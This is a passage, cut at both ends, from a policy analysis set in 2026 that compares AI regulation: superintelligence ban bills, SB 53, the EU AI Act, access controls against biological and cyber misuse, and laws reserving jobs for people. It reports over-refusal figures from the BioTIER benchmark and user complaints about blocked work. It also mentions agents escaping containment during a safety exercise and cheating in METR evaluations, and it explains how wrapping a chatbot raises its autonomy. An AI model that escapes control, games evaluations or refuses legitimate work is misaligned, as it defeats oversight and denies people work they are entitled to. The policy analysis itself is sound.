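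This makes a large difference to jobs. Suppose there are 100 kinds of cognitive work, and a model does 20 of them better than people, 60 equally well and 20 worse. The model would count as superintelligence under the summary, because it matches or exceeds people in 80 kinds of work, but it would be legal under the bill as Stan describes it, because it beats them in only 20. Employers could still use it for all 80 if it were cheap enough, because an insurer does not need a claims handler who is better than every human. A ban on AI that surpasses people would therefore allow a great deal of displacement. Extending the ban to AI that equals them would come close to banning office automation.

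The summary's wording is also broader than what specialists usually mean by superintelligence. A defence bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 uses almost the same words for artificial general intelligence, a less advanced stage at which AI could "match or exceed human intelligence" in most cognitive work. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read literally, that definition would exclude a model if people remained better at even one cognitive task.

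A court would also have to decide which humans to compare the model with. Most adults could not prepare a company's accounts or explain why a virus culture had failed, so today's models already beat the average person at both tasks. They do less well against professionals. A prosecutor could cite GPT-5.5's high score on GDPval, and the defence could cite its low score on the Remote Labor Index.

Even a precise comparison would leave out price. Suppose an AI agent does a paralegal's work as well as she does but costs $90 an hour to run, while she costs her firm $40. The firm keeps her. If a year later the agent costs $4 an hour, the firm may well replace her, although the model and its legal status are unchanged. A law that defines models by ability cannot track labour-replacing capability, which also depends on wages and computing costs. Misuse is different because a terrorist who wants a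 pathogen is not choosing between the model and a virologist on price.

### A ban on warning signs

The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call also lists deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and providing uplift in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

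The bill combines a test of general performance with a test of whether a model enables misuse. A model that was bad at office work would still be illegal if it helped people design a nerve agent. The weapons test alone separates the two kinds of capability quite well, because a company could remove virology and other weapons knowledge from a model, pass the test and keep selling the model to insurers.

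The other characteristics make this separation much harder. AI research is a job that consists largely of programming, so a model good enough to replace programmers may well be able to accelerate AI research. It may also be able to hack, as Claude Mythos Preview could without being explicitly trained to. Although the list isn't meant to protect jobs, it would therefore protect programmers' jobs more than bookkeepers'.

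The weapons test also depends on how much uplift a model must give to be banned. If any help in designing a weapon counts, the test could outlaw most leading models, since even those of 2025 helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. If the model has to turn a novice into someone who can do the laboratory work, Active Site's trial suggests that the models of 2025 would have been legal. The law should specify which threshold applies, because developers could go to prison for breaking it.

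Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill outlaws AI already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. METR gave the claim about research some support in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

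Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers do not always know what a model will be able to do. If a company trained a model for accounting and found during testing that it could also hack, the company would already possess a banned system. Prosecutors could argue that the company had known of the risk and gone ahead anyway. Cautious companies would probably stop training well short of anything that might have a listed ability, and so give up models that would have been legal.

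The sponsors argue that waiting is more dangerous. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their first announcement cited an attack on the company Hugging Face, in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" if AI development continues on its current path.

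Evidence that today's models have the listed traits casts doubt on Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. It also casts doubt on his hope that AI will bring medical breakthroughs in the meantime, because medical researchers will have to work with weaker models if the strongest ones become illegal. This evidence does not refute people who believe that today's models are already too dangerous.

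Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Sanders's separate *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would restrict data centers rather than models.

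The superintelligence bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The full bill uses the term once and never defines it, according to Reason, so a narrower bill would have to define it. A bill that covered only self-improvement would not stop people from using existing models to replace clerks or help with weapons, though it might delay stronger models.

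ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence but only monitor and restrict its precursors. This seems more workable than banning the precursors too, because a company that discovered a dangerous ability could report it and accept conditions without having already committed a crime. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

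### Naming the catastrophe

California took another approach with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

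SB 53 covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the harms it names determine what their developers must look for. Its definition of those harms excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so it concerns something close to uplift (the help a model adds beyond existing sources) rather than knowledge as such.

Job losses do not meet this definition, however large they are. Suppose companies use a model to replace 25,000 people who earn $50,000 each. The workers lose $1.25 billion in wages in the first year, more than the law's threshold for property damage. But wages are not property in this sense, the dismissals are not a single incident, and replacing staff is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. SB 53's protections for workers cover whistleblowers at AI companies.

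New York's RAISE Act began with a similar definition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments replaced this prohibition with requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which brought the act closer to California's law. Neither version treats job loss as a critical harm.

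The EU's definition is more open to interpretation. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can involve negative effects on "society as a whole", which would surely include mass unemployment. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Signatories must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, so a company could include job losses, but the code does not single them out.

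The AI Act's list of banned practices doesn't help displaced workers either. It includes social scoring, manipulation and inferring employees' emotions. Separate rules govern software that employers use to hire, monitor or dismiss people, but they don't stop an employer from replacing workers with software.

Laws based on named harms come closest to treating the two kinds of capability differently. If a model can run a call centre but can't give useful information about weapons, its developer will have little to report about weapons risk. These laws also give developers a reason to filter weapons information out of their training data, which a compute threshold doesn't. But the California and New York laws mainly require companies to describe and manage risks, so a developer that follows the procedures can still sell a model that poses a serious weapons risk.

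Congress may soon consider going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. A regulator could replace a test that has become too easy without waiting for a new law. But unless Congress limited "dangerous" to particular harms, the word could come to mean whatever an administration wanted. One president might try to block a model because of unemployment, and the next might ignore the risk of a model helping someone build weapons.

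### Autonomous, general and intelligent at once

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes prohibiting AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, because he thinks this combination makes them hard to control and able to replace people. Autonomous systems can pursue goals with little supervision, and general systems can do many kinds of task. People could still build systems that lack at least one of the three qualities, which Aguirre considers tools. He would enforce the rule partly through limits on compute. He also wants strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if nobody proves that it was careless.

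If a regulator could score a system out of ten for autonomy ($A$), generality ($G$) and intelligence ($I$), the rule would amount to a ban whenever

$$\min(A, G, I) \ge t$$

where $t$ is the score that counts as high. Suppose $t$ is 7, and a chatbot scores 2 for autonomy and 9 for each of the others. Its lowest score is 2, so it is legal. A self-driving car might score 9, 1 and 8, which also makes it legal. An office agent that scores 8 on everything is banned.

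This definition fits labour replacement better than the others, because an employer who wants to replace a worker needs software that can work on its own. But a ban based on it would not stop displacement. The car could still replace taxi drivers, and one lawyer with an excellent chatbot might do the work of three.

The definition fits misuse rather badly. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got help from models that answered questions, which did not require much autonomy. A biological design tool scores low on both autonomy and generality, so it remains legal even if it can design a dangerous virus protein. An office agent would be banned even if its developer had removed all its knowledge of biology. This mismatch is not a flaw if the aim is to prevent loss of control, which is Aguirre's main concern, but a government worried about weapons would need another rule as well.

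Users can also get around the definition, because autonomy comes partly from the software around a model. A company can sell a chatbot that does one step at a time, and a customer can write a short program that sends each answer back with an instruction to continue. The chatbot's autonomy score might rise from 2 to 8 in an afternoon. The superintelligence bill, according to its summary, deals with this by including systems that someone could easily modify. If Aguirre's rule did the same, it would probably ban many of the chatbots it was meant to allow.

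### Why a ban cannot wait for the outcome

Some campaigners want to avoid these difficulties by banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects this approach. If the outcome defines the offence, nobody can prove the offence until the outcome has occurred, and after an extinction no court would be left to try it. The law has to prohibit something that investigators can observe earlier.

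One reply is that the law often works with vague definitions, as when courts distinguish murder from manslaughter without an exact formula. The lawyer answers that society survives a court's mistake about murder but might not survive a mistake about AI. Companies also exploit vague rules, as multinationals do when they arrange their taxes to stay just within the law. An AI ban would fail if a company could follow its wording while avoiding 80 per cent of its purpose.

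The lawyer would therefore prohibit precursor abilities, such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception. This approach follows nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because an ability has no fixed quantity that an inspector could measure the way they weigh plutonium. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. The nuclear and missile figures are also closer to compute thresholds, which the lawyer dismisses as blunt proxies, than to bans. Regulators use compute thresholds to decide where to look. Similarly, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use the amounts of plutonium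 and uranium to plan how closely they must watch a country's stocks, and the missile figures come from an arrangement on exports.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does much of what the lawyer asks for. It prohibits precursors, applies inside companies as well as on the market, and carries prison sentences instead of fines that companies can treat as a business expense. But it still lacks precision. The lawyer fears that companies will exploit unclear definitions, and Reason warns that prosecutors will. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

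A law can name an outcome without waiting for it to happen. SB 53, for example, covers a foreseeable risk of mass death and requires developers to look for that risk in advance. The objection that outcome-based laws act too late is strong against laws that apply only after a catastrophe. It hardly applies to job displacement, since courts and governments still function after an insurer has dismissed its claims handlers. A legislature that cared only about jobs could define the problem by its outcome, count the people who had lost work and then act.

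### An agent that does a drug team's work

Suppose a company builds an agent on a general-purpose model trained with $2\times10^{26}$ operations. The agent reads papers, chooses targets, designs molecules, orders laboratory tests and analyses the results. With it, a pharmaceutical firm that employed 20 researchers needs only five. The company also considers two other versions of the agent. One has no knowledge of pathogens. The other stops for a scientist's approval at every step, and the firm would need eight researchers to use it.

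| | Full agent | No knowledge of pathogens | Approval at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10^{26}$ operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Better than people in most domains | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gives uplift in weapons design | Banned | Probably still banned | Banned |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Developer must assess it | Developer must assess it | Developer must assess it |
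| Autonomous, general and intelligent | Banned if general | Banned if general | Allowed |
| Researchers replaced | 15 | 15 | 12 |

The compute threshold covers all three versions, but for reasons unrelated to drugs, jobs or weapons. A rival's agent with the same skills, trained with $8\times10^{25}$ operations, would fall below the American threshold but above the European one.

The comparison with people allows all three, because pharmaceutical research is only a small part of human cognitive work. But the early summary's "broad range" might cover an agent that matches chemists, statisticians and medical writers. A regulator could also reach a different result by examining the underlying model instead of the agent, since that model might outperform people at many other tasks.

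Under Aguirre's rule, the company would argue that an agent limited to drug research is not general. If a regulator disagreed, the company could add the approval step and keep selling the agent. The firm would still replace 12 researchers, and a malicious scientist could approve each step towards a weapon.

Without knowledge of pathogens, the agent would be less dangerous and of little use for vaccines, but a firm developing heart drugs would hardly notice. The agent could probably still help design a chemical weapon, because drug researchers have to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them. The makers of the drug-discovery program that designed toxins only had to make it search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. If the company removed that ability too, the agent might satisfy the weapons test, but the firm could no longer use it to check whether a promising heart drug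 would poison patients.

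## Can control of access stop misuse while the model goes on working?

The drug firm could keep its toxicity check if the developer left the knowledge of poisons in the agent and let only approved chemists use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both control access to their models this way, using several layers of safeguards that also hinder honest users.

### Teaching a model to refuse

In post-training, a developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The model learns to refuse similar requests, but it also starts refusing harmless ones that use the same vocabulary. *Mark, Don't Erase* measured this in a 14-billion-parameter model, which refused 97 of 166 virology questions from a standard knowledge test after ordinary refusal training.

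The paper's remedy uses the marker that it places before hazardous sentences. In later training, the model sees each hazardous question with the marker, followed by the answer, and without the marker, followed by a refusal. The provider never gives the public the marker, so the public gets refusals. A model trained this way refused only 33 of the 166 virology questions. But it withheld hazardous answers slightly less reliably than a model given ordinary refusal training. When the models had to write out their answers, it got 5.3 per cent of hazardous questions right, compared with 2.0 per cent for the other model.

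Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were also better at refusing only the hazardous questions. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions more readily. Both results may be right, because a model can probably recognise a medical question with little medical knowledge, but to separate a dangerous virology question from a harmless one, it may need enough knowledge to predict roughly what the answers would be. In that case, filtering virology out of a model's training data may make its refusals less precise.

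### Screening requests and answers

Companies also use classifiers to check requests and answers while a model is in use, and can retrain these classifiers without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, which went on sale in June. When the classifier detects a restricted biology task, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers the request instead.

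Passing flagged requests on reduces the effect of false alarms, which can greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose people ask a million harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones. A classifier that stops 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones will stop 95 dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic set Fable 5's first classifier to block almost all biology requests. The company says it would otherwise have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. In August it reported that the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but not about virology, toxicology or molecular design. The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the narrower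 classifier misses a dangerous request.

In cybersecurity, the rules allow some parts of the same job and prohibit others. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the September model is allowed to look for flaws in software but not to write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

Refusals and classifiers together stop more than either does alone. If the model refuses a share $r$ of dangerous requests, the classifier stops a share $c$, and the two fail independently, then

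$$\text{Share that gets through} = (1-r)(1-c)$$

If the model refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a classifier blocks 95 per cent (both figures are invented), 0.5 per cent get through, provided the two fail independently. But a request that looks like ordinary research may get past both. If they fail on the same requests, as much as 5 per cent gets through. Even at 0.5 per cent, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The company therefore needs to know who is making the requests, so that it can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

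### Checking who is asking

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual use. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks removed. The programme's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says that an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Approved applicants join one of three tiers.

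| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

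A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Every organisation in this tier must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, which makes an account harder to lend or steal. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

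These rules favour established firms. A talented researcher who works alone can get Defense Access but not permission to write exploits, and a firm founded last month may have to wait a year. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, which some security firms' clients may dislike.

Access for biologists came later. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants when it released the two models. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, organisations describe themselves and their intended work in order to use its ordinary models for legitimate biology. Institutions can apply separately, through OpenAI's *Request access*, for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model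 for life sciences research. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also sponsors access for outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

An identity check establishes who someone is, but not what they intend to do. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes scientists who disguised the purpose of their work. Some requests reached Claude through a platform that serves many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A virologist with a real university post could pass most identity checks. Each of her requests might look legitimate even if the whole project was dangerous, so the company would have to examine many of them together.

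### The cost of a badly placed line

Developers need a way to tell whether their safeguards block the right requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for this, built at SecureBio. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 requests in three sets. The first set has 249 requests about the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, which a model should refuse to discuss with almost anyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses, which verified scientists should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 are harmless, although many mention viruses or biological weapons as a textbook might.

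The researchers sent each request ten times to each of 52 models. If the company's filter did not block a request, three other AI models judged whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. The table combines the first two sets because an ordinary user should get neither.

| Model | Dangerous and dual-use requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 per cent | 76.3 per cent |
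| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5 per cent | 78.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 67.2 per cent | Nearly all |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1 per cent | Nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6 per cent | Nearly all |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests. Most of those requests were close to a dangerous subject, so a pupil revising for a biology exam would be refused far less often. The refusals would most affect people who study or teach infectious disease.

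Stricter safeguards do not always reduce a model's usefulness this much. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of the dangerous and dual-use requests from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals fell to 52.3 per cent. A regulator who approved a model's safeguards in May would therefore have had to test them again by July.

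Almost all the models had weak safeguards on the same subject, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. Most models answered every request about it, and it accounted for over 40 per cent of the dangerous and dual-use requests that the four strictest Claude models answered. This is a reason to doubt that separate safeguards fail independently. BioTIER measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful. It tests single requests without any attempt to get round the safeguards, so a determined person might get more requests answered than the scores suggest.

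Users complained loudly about Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that harmless requests set them off and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Developers had similar complaints about the cybersecurity blocks. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

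Access controls can also restrict legitimate research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted places to researchers in August, but biologists and chemists could use only the weaker Opus models. Anthropic illustrates why the line is hard to draw with the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked questions about such toxins would also have blocked that research. OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Its special programme accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so it does not help a scientist at a small university without one.

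Marshall and colleagues recommend giving verified scientists access to the dual-use set under their institutions' supervision. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built reliable checks for this in biology. Users can share passwords, and institutions vary in how closely they watch their staff.

### Checking orders for DNA

A supplier of synthetic DNA screens an order by comparing its sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If there is a match, the supplier asks the customer to show a legitimate need. The check works the same way whether the customer's plan came from a chatbot, a design tool or a colleague.

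In the United States, most screening has been voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration issued rules directing federally funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required every supplier to screen, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would. Britain had voluntary guidance. The European Commission had proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which still needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

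When screening is voluntary, a customer whom one supplier turns away can look for another that asks fewer questions. Users can also bypass suppliers with machines that make short pieces of DNA in their own laboratories. Even when an order is screened, the software can fail to recognise a sequence. Scientists in the United States, Switzerland and Britain showed in the journal *Science* that AI could exploit weaknesses in screening software, and they helped to fix those weaknesses. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits are making materials easier to obtain in general. Screening is still valuable because it creates an obstacle that better advice from a chatbot does not remove, but it covers only projects that need synthetic DNA.

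### Export rules and the people who test models

US law can make international work of this kind difficult. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that American export rules cover some information about pathogens and toxins as well as physical goods. If an American shares such information with a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Many of the best people for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons are foreigners, and the test results may also contain controlled information.

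A licence can take a month or more, while competing companies want to finish their tests in weeks. A company can wait, leave foreign experts out of the tests or risk prosecution. Bloomfield and colleagues add that American testers may worry about a rule against assisting the design of biological weapons, since they deliberately try to get a model to describe the steps. Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to state that honest testing does not break this rule, and to exempt approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

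Several provisions narrow the problem. Information that is already public is mostly exempt. The Commerce and State Departments can both issue permits that last several years, and Commerce often requires no licence for citizens of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which includes most Western allies. The main difficulty is the State Department's stricter rules on military information, which make no such exception for biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues also see some benefit in export law. A developer might be liable if its public model gave controlled information to a foreigner, so it has a reason to test the model before release.

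Export controls have also determined who may use a finished model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and that some US organisations regained access after the government lifted export controls. Mythos 5.1 also went first to American organisations. A hospital abroad may face the same attackers as an American one but wait longer for a model that could find its security weaknesses.

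### When the weights are public

Refusals, classifiers and identity checks protect a model only while the provider runs it, so they all fail once the weights are public. The marker in *Mark, Don't Erase* would not help, because it is designed only for attackers who do not have the weights. The only safeguard a developer can apply that lasts after release is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, and further training can restore some of that knowledge. DNA screening still works, because it does not depend on the model.

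Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests, even before anyone modifies them. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 dangerous and dual-use requests in BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues argue that a strict policy at one company gives incomplete protection, because someone whom Claude refuses can ask another model. How much this matters depends on the quality of the answers, since an older model may answer but get the difficult details wrong.

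In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. A few months can make a large difference. Fable 5.1, released in September, completed 17.9 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and by December its successor, Fable 5.2, completed 41.3 per cent. The Mythos versions' score on a cybersecurity test rose from 61.7 to 76.3 per cent. An attacker with an open-weight model is therefore at a real disadvantage, but only until those models catch up. If they are eight months behind, access control keeps a new dangerous ability out of general circulation for about eight months.

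Those months are probably worth more in cybersecurity than in biology. A company that uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw is safe from attacks on that flaw, even after everyone has an equally good model. Biologists cannot repair human bodies in the same way. They can use the time to develop vaccines and improve screening, but this may take years.

Access control may also affect how long the lag lasts. Anthropic says that some operators use thousands of fake accounts to collect a closed model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. They can then sell the copy or put it online for free, without adequate safeguards. Checking every customer's identity would make large-scale distillation harder, but it would also require millions of people with ordinary questions to prove who they are. A government could instead forbid companies to publish the weights of dangerous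 models. But an American ban would not bind Chinese developers, so it might leave the most capable open-weight models available.

### What happens to jobs

Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on freelance projects with its safeguards switched on. On the business tasks of AutomationBench, it scored 51.4 per cent, up from 31.4 for Fable 5.1. Even on a test of scientific research, it scored 74.6 per cent, close to the 75.3 scored by its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. The safeguards reduced performance more in programming, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on one test and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. These losses would not noticeably affect an insurer that wants software to replace its claims handlers.

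Supporters of rapid automation will see this as the main advantage of access control. A government can make it harder to misuse a model for a biological attack without giving up cheaper accounting or a faster search for new drugs. A union will see it as a failing, because its members get the same limited protection from an epidemic as everyone else but no protection from losing their jobs.

Access rules do affect employment in the few occupations whose ordinary work is dual use. As long as Fable refuses to help with virology, a laboratory without special access cannot use it to replace a virologist. Approval removes this protection, so a security firm with Red Team Access may need fewer testers to serve the same number of clients. However, if the firm serves clients through what Anthropic calls a managed service, its own staff must still operate the model and review the work before the client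 receives it. Anthropic presumably made that rule to keep unapproved people away from the model, but the rule also keeps some testers employed.

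## Can rules for workplaces, taxes or limits on computing slow displacement?

Access controls don't stop an insurer from replacing its claims handlers with AI, so a government that wants to protect their jobs needs other tools. It can reserve certain work for people, tax the use of AI, or limit the computing that employers can buy, none of which changes what the model is able to do.

### A million workers and one attacker

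Such tools can slow displacement because replacing workers takes far more AI than misusing it does. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If one agent does one employee's work at the same speed, replacing a million employees takes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

agent-hours a year. Someone who keeps one agent working on a biological weapon for 2,000 hours uses a millionth of that. If a government halved the supply of agent-hours, employers could replace fewer people, but the attacker would easily find the few hours he needed. A higher price would not stop him either. At $4 an hour his whole project costs only $8,000.

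Agents may work faster than people, but that would reduce the hours needed for replacing workers and for misuse in the same proportion. A misuse project may also need many agents, but even a thousand of them working all year would use only a thousandth of the hours needed to replace a million people. This comparison depends most on the assumption that a capable model already exists. Training a new model takes far more chips than running it, so a limit on computing could delay new dangerous abilities but would not remove existing ones.

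Halving the supply would probably not halve displacement, because many agent-hours replace nobody. If people use $Q$ agent-hours a year and a share $s$ of them replaces staff, the number of workers replaced is

$$N = \frac{sQ}{2{,}000}$$

If AI agents worked 4 billion hours and half of those hours replaced staff, a million workers would lose their jobs. If the government then cut the supply to 2 billion hours, the price would rise, and employers who save a whole salary would outbid students and charities. The share of hours that replaces staff might rise to 80 per cent, and 800,000 workers would still lose their jobs.

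Noah Smith has suggested on his blog, Noahpinion, that a simple regulation reserving resources for human use could keep people from becoming economically obsolete. Most legislators have started more narrowly, by reserving particular jobs.

### Jobs that California reserves for people

California passed several laws on AI at work in 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine bills they had pushed for. The unions had told Governor Gavin Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president.

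Three of the year's laws reserve work for people. SB 928 requires all faculty members and instructors of record at California State University to be human, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*. Earlier laws had done the same for the state's community colleges. AB 2148 extends the principle to public school staff and contractors from January 2027. EdSource reports in *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* that the bill originally restricted much more, including employment decisions based on AI, but legislators narrowed it because of concerns about how it would work.

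The third law, AB 1979, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can exercise their own judgement when they receive advice from software. Paperwork and routine messages are exempt. As of August, the bill also barred AI from directing unlicensed staff in licensed work, according to the Medical Board of California (2026). Without that provision, a clinic could replace a nurse with an assistant who follows a program's instructions.

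These laws can protect jobs by specifying who does the work, but they don't set how many people an employer must keep. The California Legislature's *SB 928* (2026) still lets university employees use AI tools to assist them. A university with 500 lecturers who each teach 100 students could have AI mark the essays, give each lecturer 200 students and employ only 250 lecturers, while every instructor of record remained human.

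Hospitals could do something similar. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan but only two to check an AI's reading, one radiologist can approve as many scans as five could read. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys laws that keep a person involved in automated decisions. The weakest laws it covers require only some kind of human review, and a cursory glance can become an "escape clause". Stronger laws let workers override the software, or they list tasks that AI may not do. An Illinois bill, for example, lists nursing assessments, care plans and triage. A list leaves an employer less room to argue, but it needs frequent revision as the work changes.

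Newsom vetoed two California bills described in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). AB 2575 would have given health workers more protection when they override AI software. SB 903 would have allowed AI to score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Even if a nurse has the right to use her own judgement, she may not have time to do so when her manager expects 40 approvals an hour.

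Customers can also avoid these laws. AB 1979 subjects health chatbots to medical privacy rules, but its ban on independent clinical work applies to clinics and hospitals. A patient can describe her symptoms to a chatbot at home instead of visiting a clinic, and a student can take an automated course from a company in another state.

### The bills that Newsom vetoed

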